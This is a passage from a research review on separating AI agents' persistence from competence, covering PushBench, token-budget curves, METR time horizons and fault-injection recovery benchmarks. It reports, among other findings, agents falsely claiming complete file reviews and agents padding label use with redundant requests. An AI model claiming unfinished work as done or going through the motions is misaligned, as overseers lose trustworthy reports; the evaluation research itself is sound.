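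Tracking progress eliminated duplicate submissions on the retrieval tasks and brought all three models to success rates between 69% and 78%. On Native, gpt-4.1-mini rose from 1 success to 26. Because a weak model did as well as a strong one, the controller may have been doing much of the task itself, and a further test suggests that it was. With gpt-4.1 on LangGraph, dropping duplicates helped no more than blocking early exits did. Remembering the pages raised success to 44.4%, and combining the two did not change that. The full controller reached 72.2% because it also submitted items that the agent's searches had already found, which is closer to doing the task than to tracking progress.

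### Memory without enforcement

Two memory systems give better evidence that the agents had lost track of their work, since neither stops an agent from exiting. One adds a record of earlier observations, actions, submissions and searched pages to LangGraph. With this record, gpt-5.4 completed 26 tasks, up from 6. It also completed 26 with Letta/MemGPT, a separate system for managing an agent's memory. So a record was enough to bring gpt-5.4 close to the full controller's result.

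Weaker models benefited much less from the same help. With the two memory systems, gpt-4.1 completed 17 and 16 retrieval tasks, while gpt-4.1-mini completed 2 and 0. On the work units, gpt-5.4 succeeded in 41.7% of backlogs with the LangGraph memory and 45.8% with Letta/MemGPT, compared with 25% with the tracking controller.

### Were the steps easy?

The work-unit results are odd for a test of persistence, because gpt-5.4 without tracking or memory didn't get a single unit accepted in 96 runs. Fatigue over a long job can't explain a failure to complete the first chore. Cai and colleagues found that some agents inspected the same material repeatedly, some never called the checker, and some never submitted anything. With tracking, gpt-5.4 averaged between six and seven accepted units per backlog, so it could do many of the chores once something kept it to the procedure.

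But some chores were probably not easy. Across the three models, agents with tracking completed all 18 backlogs that contained only file validation, while agents without it completed none. On backlogs of consistency checks, even agents with tracking completed none, and they averaged a third of a unit. Testing each kind of chore separately, with a target of one, would have shown which ones the agents could do at all.

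A smaller set of coding repairs did include targets of one. Native and LangGraph completed nothing there under the standard and blocking controllers, while Aider, an open-source coding agent, completed 91.7%. The repairs were feasible, and a harness designed for editing code accounted for most of the difference, so a score of zero in such cases is very weak evidence about persistence.

### Claude Code and Codex CLI

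Cai and colleagues also gave the 18 largest retrieval tasks to two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running gpt-5.4. Both could check the verified count at any time and were instructed to continue until it reached the target. Each completed 7 of the 9 tasks that required 50 items and 3 of the 9 that required 100. A second prompt included instructions to keep a checklist of accepted items, searched pages and the number remaining. This prompt changed how often the agents repeated themselves but not how many tasks they completed.

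The totals were the same for both products and both prompts, possibly because every agent failed the same tasks. If no agent could complete two of the 50-item tasks and six of the 100-item tasks, the highest possible total across the whole retrieval set would be 28 of 36, which is the best result any agent achieved. A list of the tasks each agent failed would show whether this match is a coincidence. If the same eight tasks explain it, the fall from 7 to 3 is due more to those tasks than to agents losing persistence at high counts.

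### Is poor bookkeeping a lack of competence?

An agent that submits the same file for the fifth time is still trying, but it fails because it hasn't kept track of what it has already done. That is a failure of competence, though not at finding files. The failure may be due more to the harness than to the model, since the jump from 6 to 26 successes suggests that plain LangGraph gave gpt-5.4 too little of its own history.

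Sinha and colleagues show that agents can get worse at a task over a long run even when they have no opportunity to give up. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then gave them one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell too. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation history, models made more new errors the more planted ones there were. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Testing a step once in isolation therefore doesn't show how hard it will be at turn 100.

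The "knowing-doing gap" can also appear when an agent has to keep track of a task. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared several ways of giving an agent the same up-to-date record of a task. Showing the record as a text checklist failed for both open models at every task size. Giving an instruction at each turn, or refusing actions that conflicted with the record, generally worked better. Reasoning at each turn made the written record sufficient only for a frontier agent. In *OptionWorld* (2026), which simulates a personal assistant's work over 60 days, nearly half of the failures came after the agent had found the main facts in time. Reminders could get the agent to resume an action, but the rest of the work could still miss the deadline.

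These failures are harder to classify. The agent may have misread the facts, as some of the assistants did, or understood them and done nothing. A lack of persistence is a convincing explanation only if the agent knows that work remains, has the means and the budget to do it, and stops anyway. The best candidates in PushBench are the 10 retrieval tasks that gpt-5.4 failed with the LangGraph memory, because it stopped early in all 10 with budget left. But the tracking controller also failed 8 tasks, by running out of budget. If these were mostly the same tasks, gpt-5.4 would have gained very little by continuing.

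PushBench therefore separates skill at the individual step from everything else, but it groups persistence with bookkeeping. On the retrieval tasks, most of the failures that looked like weak persistence seem to have been bookkeeping failures, at least for gpt-5.4. To isolate persistence, evaluators would need to give every agent a complete record, confirm that the agent can read it, and use only tasks that some agent has finished.

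### Beyond countable tasks

The sample is small, with 36 retrieval tasks from three projects and one attempt per agent at each task in each condition. For gpt-4.1 on LangGraph, blocking early exits raised success by 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 22.2, so it may not have helped. The effect of tracking is much more certain, at 61.1 points for gpt-5.4 on the same harness, with an interval from 44.4 to 77.8. The method also needs a countable goal and a verifier that responds during the work. A literature review has no natural target count, and often nobody can judge it until the end.

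When the steps are harder, managing the list for the agent can even lower its success rate. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 repetitive office jobs, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report. GPT-5.4 got 51.4% of the individual items right but finished only 11.5% of the jobs, while people finished 82.6%. In one run it entered two of five files and moved on to emailing the form. Wu and colleagues then had a coordinating program hand out the items one at a time to another agent, based on GPT-5. Its success on individual items fell from 25.3% to 16.0%, because mistakes on one item left the shared form in a state that misled the agent working on the next.

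Helping agents continue has also had mixed effects on more realistic work. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested a mode that keeps a goal active until the agent has validated the result, and a loop that restarts the agent with a progress file. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 26.1 to 31.8 with the goal mode and to 27.6 with the restart loop. The stronger GPT-5.5 scored 42.6 without either and gained less than a point from each. This fits the warning in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* that harnesses contain assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which go out of date as models improve. Long coding jobs remain hard even for better models, though. In *LoopsBench* (2026), sending agents back to work reduced early stalls and increased partial progress, but the best combination of model and harness completed only 25% of tasks.

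False completion was rare in PushBench's work-unit runs but is common elsewhere. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review a set of files and checked whether they had opened them all. Opening a file is a very easy step, but the agents, which included eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools, left files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Requiring them to delegate to subagents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

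Forgetting the goal altogether seems to be less of a problem for recent models. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games in runs of around a thousand model calls, and checked whether their actions still served the task. On large builds, 100% of gpt-6.1-sol's actions did, even in the last quarter of the run. By then it followed its original plan less closely, mostly because the user had approved changes. This measure covers only the actions an agent takes, so an agent that stayed on task for half the game and then stopped could still get a perfect score.

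## Did the agent fail, or did it stop too soon?

An agent can leave work unfinished because it reaches the evaluator's limit or because it stops with budget left. Raising the limit tests the first explanation. If the agent then succeeds, it already had the ability, and the old limit kept it from finishing. But a higher limit doesn't help an agent that stops on its own. An agent that always quits after 2 million tokens will score the same with a budget of 10 million as with 100 million, and its results will look just like those of an agent that has reached the end of its ability.

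Evaluators therefore need to know how many tokens each run used and why it ended, as well as the score at each budget. To find out what an agent could have done after it chose to stop, they also have to make it continue.

### Reading a curve of success against tokens

Evaluators can measure success at several token budgets from a single set of runs. They run the task with a large budget and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first found the solution. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and one never does. The success rate is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. This method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may be wrong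 if it knows its budget and plans around it.

If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *More compute, more capability*. To judge whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate y at the token cap with the rate at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

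The result, g, is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent solves 60% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 61.5% with 10 million, g is 1.5/log₁₀(2), or about 5. They treat any g below 1 as flat.

A flat curve can mean different things. On The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack with 32 milestones, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached its limit early, while Mythos Preview had already passed most of the milestones.

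The curves also can't fall, because a run keeps the credit for its best answer even if the agent later replaces it with a worse one. They therefore hide the harm that continuing can do. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

### What larger budgets revealed

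The main experiment tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, half of them with feedback on its answers. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary so that the agent could continue. The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the experiment's cap.

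| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

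The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. AISI also reports a gain of about 25% for the two software benchmarks when the token limit increases from 1 million to 10 million, but most published tests of these benchmarks already allow more than 1 million.

HealthBench had by far the largest proportional increase in budget, but its scores barely improved. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. An agent answering a medical question without tools has nothing to check its answer against, so the scores may have stayed flat as much from a lack of feedback as from a lack of knowledge.

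A fixed cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled person needs. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied a lot. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

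Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did. An evaluator who keeps the same cap every year will therefore tend to underestimate progress, and may attribute a growing number of failures to inability when the cap caused them.

### Continuing after the first answer

Most evaluations end the run when the agent submits an answer. McFadyen and colleagues instead had the harness invite the agent to refine its answer or try something quite different, up to 999 times. In one condition, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the run. Otherwise, a run ended when the agent ran out of tokens or when a separate model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

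The improvement after the first answer estimates how much an agent loses by stopping when it thinks it has finished. Without feedback, the improvement was 12.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, 8.4 on TerminalBench and 5.3 on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, the first answer was right a little over half the time, so continuing fixed roughly a quarter of the initial failures.

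That quarter is an estimate of q, the share of abandoned tasks that an agent would have solved by continuing. It is better than PushBench's estimate because the agent continued the same run and received no hint about whether its answer was right. On most benchmarks such an estimate would be too high, because it counts any correct answer, even one the agent later discarded. This matters little on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer kept it.

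Feedback raised the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam from 9.3 to 25.2 points. Feedback gives the agent a reason to keep going, but it also makes the question easier by letting the agent rule out wrong answers and guess again, so not all of the increase is due to extra persistence.

The runs with feedback ended as follows.

| Benchmark | Correct answer | Repeated answer | Out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
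| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

On the first three benchmarks, most failed runs ended with the agent repeating an answer after learning it was wrong. A larger budget would not have helped in those runs. On TerminalBench, more than a third of the failures came from running out of tokens, so the agent might have solved some of those tasks with a larger budget.

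When an agent repeats the same wrong answer, the reason is harder to identify. The agent may have no better idea, which is a limit of competence, or it may have stopped looking for one. The repeated answers fit both explanations, so an evaluator would have to read the agent's work between answers to see whether it had tried anything new.

### One long run or ten short ones

If an agent is stuck on a bad approach, more time on the same attempt may help less than a fresh start. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by comparing one run that used the whole cap with ten independent runs that each used a tenth of it. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them solved the task.

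Splitting the budget raised success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. The gain was 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to work for a long time before it makes progress. On FrontierMath, the three newest models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

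Ten runs also give an agent ten chances to be lucky, and in ordinary use somebody would have to pick out the right answer. Even so, the large gains on the question benchmarks are a reason not to treat every failure to continue as a lack of persistence. On those questions, starting again was often a better use of tokens than continuing the same attempt.

### Resources used and gain per unit

Some tasks have no finishing line. An agent that is making a program faster can nearly always look for a further improvement, so it has to decide when the result is good enough. Its total improvement is then the product of two quantities:

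total gain = resources used × average gain per unit of resource

Researchers applied this split in a June 2026 experiment, calling the first factor propensity and the second efficiency. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would get a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write poems that pleased a hidden judge. Opus could learn the judge's taste only by requesting scores for poems, called labels, and its budget was the number of labels it could request.

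Suppose two agents, C and D, have 10,000 labels each.

| Agent | Labels used | Points gained per 1,000 labels | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2,000 | 15 | 30 |
| D | 6,000 | 5 | 30 |
| C in a better harness | 3,000 | 20 | 60 |

C and D get the same score, but C learns more from each label and D keeps going for longer. The better harness doubles C's score because C uses 1.5 times as many labels and gains 1.33 times as much from each one.

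The split is less reliable when improvements get harder to find. If C gains 30 points from its first 2,000 labels and only 10 from the next 2,000, its average falls from 15 points per thousand labels to 10. Its skill hasn't changed, and it looks less efficient only because it kept going. Comparing two agents after the same number of labels avoids this problem.

In the experiment, raising the budget made the agent use more labels but a smaller share of those available. The best combination of instructions and harness roughly doubled its score at every budget. Telling the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible improved its results without increasing the number of labels it used. The same message raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 with a budget of 1,000 labels.

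This message encourages the agent but also tells it something about the task. An agent that thinks 4 out of 10 is the highest achievable score has a good reason to stop there, and the message removes that reason. A long instruction to really try that included nothing specific to the task didn't help. That result seems to conflict with the improvement Everitt and colleagues got from "really go for it", though the models and tasks were different.

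The researchers also tried to make the agent continue. In one harness, they told it that the final evaluation would unlock only after it had used 95% of its labels. The agent used them, but largely by requesting big batches of scores for instructions it had already tested. In another harness, they answered every submission with a demand to work harder. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent declared that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, with more than half the labels left on average. Forcing an agent to use its full budget doesn't show what it could have achieved with it, because the agent may waste the rest.

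Two other changes worked much better. One replaced the agent after each submission with a fresh copy that had a summary and the old files, and the other regularly condensed the agent's history. Agents in these harnesses worked for longer and scored higher. If they had run out of ideas before, a fresh start should not have helped so much. But a shorter history may also improve a model's reasoning, so the gains may not all come from persistence.

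A further test shows that the split depends on which resource the evaluator counts. With 1,000 labels, agents already used nearly all of them. Regular resets made them use about 2.4 times as many tokens on the same number of labels, and their scores rose. The agents became more efficient in their use of labels, but they did so by working harder as measured in tokens, so an agent that uses its whole budget of one resource may still be holding back on another.

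### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. If t is the time a person needs, h the horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the agent's chance of success is

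p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, the task has to be 4^(1/b) times shorter than h. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives a b of about 0.86.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of solving every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

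A long task in METR's sense differs from the long lists in PushBench. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem exposes another.

The first study estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had solved most of the tasks, leaving few that could show its limit.

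By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the range. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. For instance, when they had to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful.

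Exact horizons depend a lot on the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Equal steps on the scale also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

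### Why the horizon mixes ability with persistence

METR calculates horizons from success rates, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may give up on half the ten-hour tasks or may be able to solve only half. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to a mistake takes both the skill to find another approach and the willingness to try it, and the horizon rises with either.

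An agent's measured time horizon also depends on the evaluator's token budget. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, the 80% horizon of frontier models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, which guards against the evaluator cutting it off, but an agent that submits too early still counts as having failed.

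Human persistence also affects METR's time horizons, because METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it and ignores those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate.

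### How long a coding agent works between human turns

Running time is a separate measure that companies can collect from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and then fell somewhat.

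Longer turns don't necessarily mean greater persistence. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and an agent that divides its work among several copies will also have shorter turns. Turns get longer when users take on more ambitious projects and can get shorter when many beginners join. Anthropic observes only the combined effect. It notes that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that changes in the users and the product caused much of the growth.

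The length of a turn also doesn't show whether the agent stopped at the right moment. In a sample of turns that Claude ended itself, it stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). In another 12%, it stopped to ask for missing passwords or access, which may be when an agent should stop. Many of the other stops could have been premature without any difference in turn length.

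Anthropic compares its figures for the length of Claude Code's turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they use in practice. It also cautions that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, and the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, almost exactly the length of Claude Code's longest turns.

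## How is recovery from setbacks measured apart from skill?

Agents also stop or go wrong because something around them breaks, such as a service timing out, a function disappearing, or a database returning a wrong number. To study this, evaluators take a task the agent can already do, break something partway through, and compare the results with those from the unbroken task. Everitt and colleagues' falling tower is a simple example.

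Evaluators could instead wait for agents to make their own mistakes, but those mistakes tend to cluster on hard tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for GPT-4 editing code in a harness called SWE-agent. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have disrupted the agent's later attempts, or the edits that failed at first may have been harder. Injecting a fault largely avoids this ambiguity, because the evaluator decides which runs get one.

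### Pairing each broken run with a clean one

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, run every task twice from the same starting conditions, once with a fault and once without. If N is the number of pairs, D the number in which the clean run succeeded, and R the number in which both runs succeeded, then

competence = D / N

recovery = R / D

In the main experiment, N was 2,880, D was 2,406 and R was 1,124, so competence (D/N) was 83.5% and recovery (R/D) was 46.7%. Dividing R by N would give 39.0%, but that would count tasks the agent couldn't do anyway as failures to recover.

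The formula treats one clean success as proof that the agent can do the task. Suppose an agent completes a task in 60% of runs, whether or not there is a fault. The fault does no harm, yet the formula gives a recovery rate of 60%. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, checked for this by repeating the clean runs. Two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so in that experiment even a harmless fault would appear to prevent more than a third of recoveries. The problem is smaller for tasks that agents complete reliably, such as one of UndoBench's subscription renewals, which they completed in all 80 clean runs.

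### When the first route closes

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether agents could find a second way to reach a goal. Its benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for looking things up. An agent searches for suitable functions, writes code to call them and reads the output. Every question has at least two solutions with no functions in common, typically one that uses a single function and another that combines several.

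When the agent first calls a function that would solve the problem, the environment disables that function and returns a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." The other solution still works. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No fault | With fault | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
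| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

Success rates would fall somewhat even if no agent ever gave up, because a clean run requires only one solution and a broken run requires both. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finding each solution, independently of the other. It would find at least one 75% of the time and both 25% of the time, a steeper fall than any in the table. Finding one solution to a real question is unlikely to be independent of finding the other, so this example shows only that a large fall doesn't prove weak persistence.

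The failures also suggest that searching was the main difficulty. In 53% to 66% of them, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. The agent tried the right function and gave up on getting it to work in only 6% to 14%. When Wang and colleagues removed the search step and listed only the functions that the question needed, the fault barely reduced Qwen's accuracy, so Qwen evidently did take another route when it could see one. When the list also included about 80 irrelevant functions, Qwen's accuracy under the fault fell below 40%.

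Larger models answered more questions, but the fault hurt them about as much as it hurt smaller models. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its own tasks, where fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than general performance did. It concludes that recovery is a distinct ability. The results suggest that recovery is partly separate from general skill, but what the models lack could as easily be skill at searching or checking as willingness to continue.

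### Noticing, replanning and finishing

An agent can fail to recover because it didn't notice the fault, because it noticed but repeated the same action, or because it tried a different approach and couldn't complete it. Kraishan scored these stages separately in 1,920 runs of six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Four kinds of fault each occurred once, usually early in the run. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produced an error message. With the fourth kind, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value.

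To measure noticing, Kraishan had a separate language model read the result and the agent's next words, then judge whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model wasn't told whether there had been a fault. Its judgements matched a person's in 85.9% of the cases that both coded. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as not noticing. To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the environment with that of the agent's own clean run.

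| Fault | Agent noticed a problem | Same end state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Recovery rates for the other three faults are within the normal variation between clean runs, so without the repeated clean runs these faults would have looked far more harmful than they were. Wrong values are more worrying than their recovery rate suggests, because an agent that reports a wrong balance to the user may still leave the environment as it should be, and this measure would count that as a recovery. *When Tools Fail* scored recovery differently and found it 37% lower after silent faults than after explicit errors.

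The stages also varied independently between models. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups recovered at about the same rate. An evaluation that recorded only recovery would have missed both differences.

After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, but repeated the exact same call three times in under 2% of runs. Most of these agents were varying their attempts, so a simple count of retries would have made them look stuck.

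### When trying again does harm

In UndoBench's main experiment, the agent asked a service to do something, such as charge a customer for a renewal, and the service did it, but the confirmation never arrived. An agent that tries again may charge the customer twice. Sah and colleagues tested two small Llama models with three recovery methods. One method, which repeated a failed call up to three times, caused duplicate actions in 53.3% of runs.

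More capable models had the same trouble. With plain retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81.0% of the clean runs but recovered in only 21.1% of those cases, and GLM-5.2 completed 77.1% and recovered in 21.9%. These agents usually failed because they, or the harness, retried without checking, so a low recovery score here doesn't indicate a lack of persistence.

These scores may depend little on the agent, as two changes to the setting show. Plain retries recovered 78.4% of the runs when the fault occurred before the service had done anything, compared with 21.5% when it occurred afterwards. When Sah and colleagues made all the services recognise and ignore duplicate requests, recovery rose to 97.2%. A single recovery rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the fault, its timing and the services involved.

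*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) compares different ways for a harness to deliver the same failure text and finds that the delivery affects whether the agent retries, fixes the call or stops.

Advice about recovery has had mixed effects. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared such advice with a neutral reminder across 1,944 planned runs. The prompts supplied the text that agents had to post, so the tasks tested execution, not writing. In three comparisons, the advice changed success by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points, and missing results left the last two inconclusive. A revised version helped GPT-4o mini, but Sol and Claude already completed every recoverable case, so faults this simple can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

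### High agreement, almost no recovery

Some evaluators save the state of a failed run as a checkpoint and try several recovery actions from it, such as retrying the step, verifying the work so far or handing the task to another agent. To check that their choice of the best action is stable, they repeat the comparison and count how often the same action wins. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this agreement can be high even when none of the actions works.

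Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time, and two others succeed 20% and 10% of the time. An evaluator tries each once.

| Result | Success rates 0.9 and 0.8 | Success rates 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First action better | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Second action better | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Tied | 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% | 0.02 + 0.72 = 74% |

The two columns have identical percentages, although the ties are mostly shared successes in one and mostly shared failures in the other. For either column, two repetitions of the comparison would give the same result about 59% of the time.

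If the evaluator records only which action won, more trials can't distinguish success rates of p₁ and p₂ from rates of 1 − p₂ and 1 − p₁. Turning every success into a failure reverses which action is better, and swapping the names of the two actions reverses it back, so both pairs of rates always produce the same pattern of winners. The average success rate of the two actions, 85% in one case and 15% in the other, is enough to distinguish them.

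Xu and colleagues found the same problem in 864 runs from 12 checkpoints, using three GPT-5.6 models. With one trial per action, repeated comparisons for the Luna model agreed 85.4% of the time, but every agreement was a tie in which all the actions had failed. The winning actions succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh runs. In 487 of the 864 runs, the model broke the rules of the test procedure, so the low success rates may partly reflect trouble with the procedure.

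Agreement can also fall when recovery works well. On a set of planning tasks, agreement for the Terra model dropped from 40.4% to 8.3% as the number of trials per action rose from one to four, because extra trials broke the ties. Its success rate stayed at about 76%.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with three other quantities: the share of comparisons in which every action failed both times, the success rate of the chosen action in fresh runs, and the average success rate across all actions. Evaluators can calculate them all from results they already have. Proving which action is best requires far more data. Running 128 trials of each action was nearly always enough when their success rates differed by 40 percentage points, but even 512 trials were almost never enough when the rates differed by 6 points.

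### Does the risk of failure fall during a long task?

Fault injection tests recovery from one setback at a known time. An agent on a long task may meet many unplanned setbacks, and researchers have tried to infer how well it copes with them from how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. They use survival analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Its central quantity is the hazard, which here is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far.

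Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is METR's 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Ord explains this by describing a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any of them fails the whole task. This would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

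A constant hazard predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues' estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter, which is within the margin of error. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, after he saw the results of fitting this curve to METR's data. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a co-author of METR's time-horizon study, also notes that the fitted failure rate falls as a task goes on, and warns against treating human time as proportional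 to an agent's steps.

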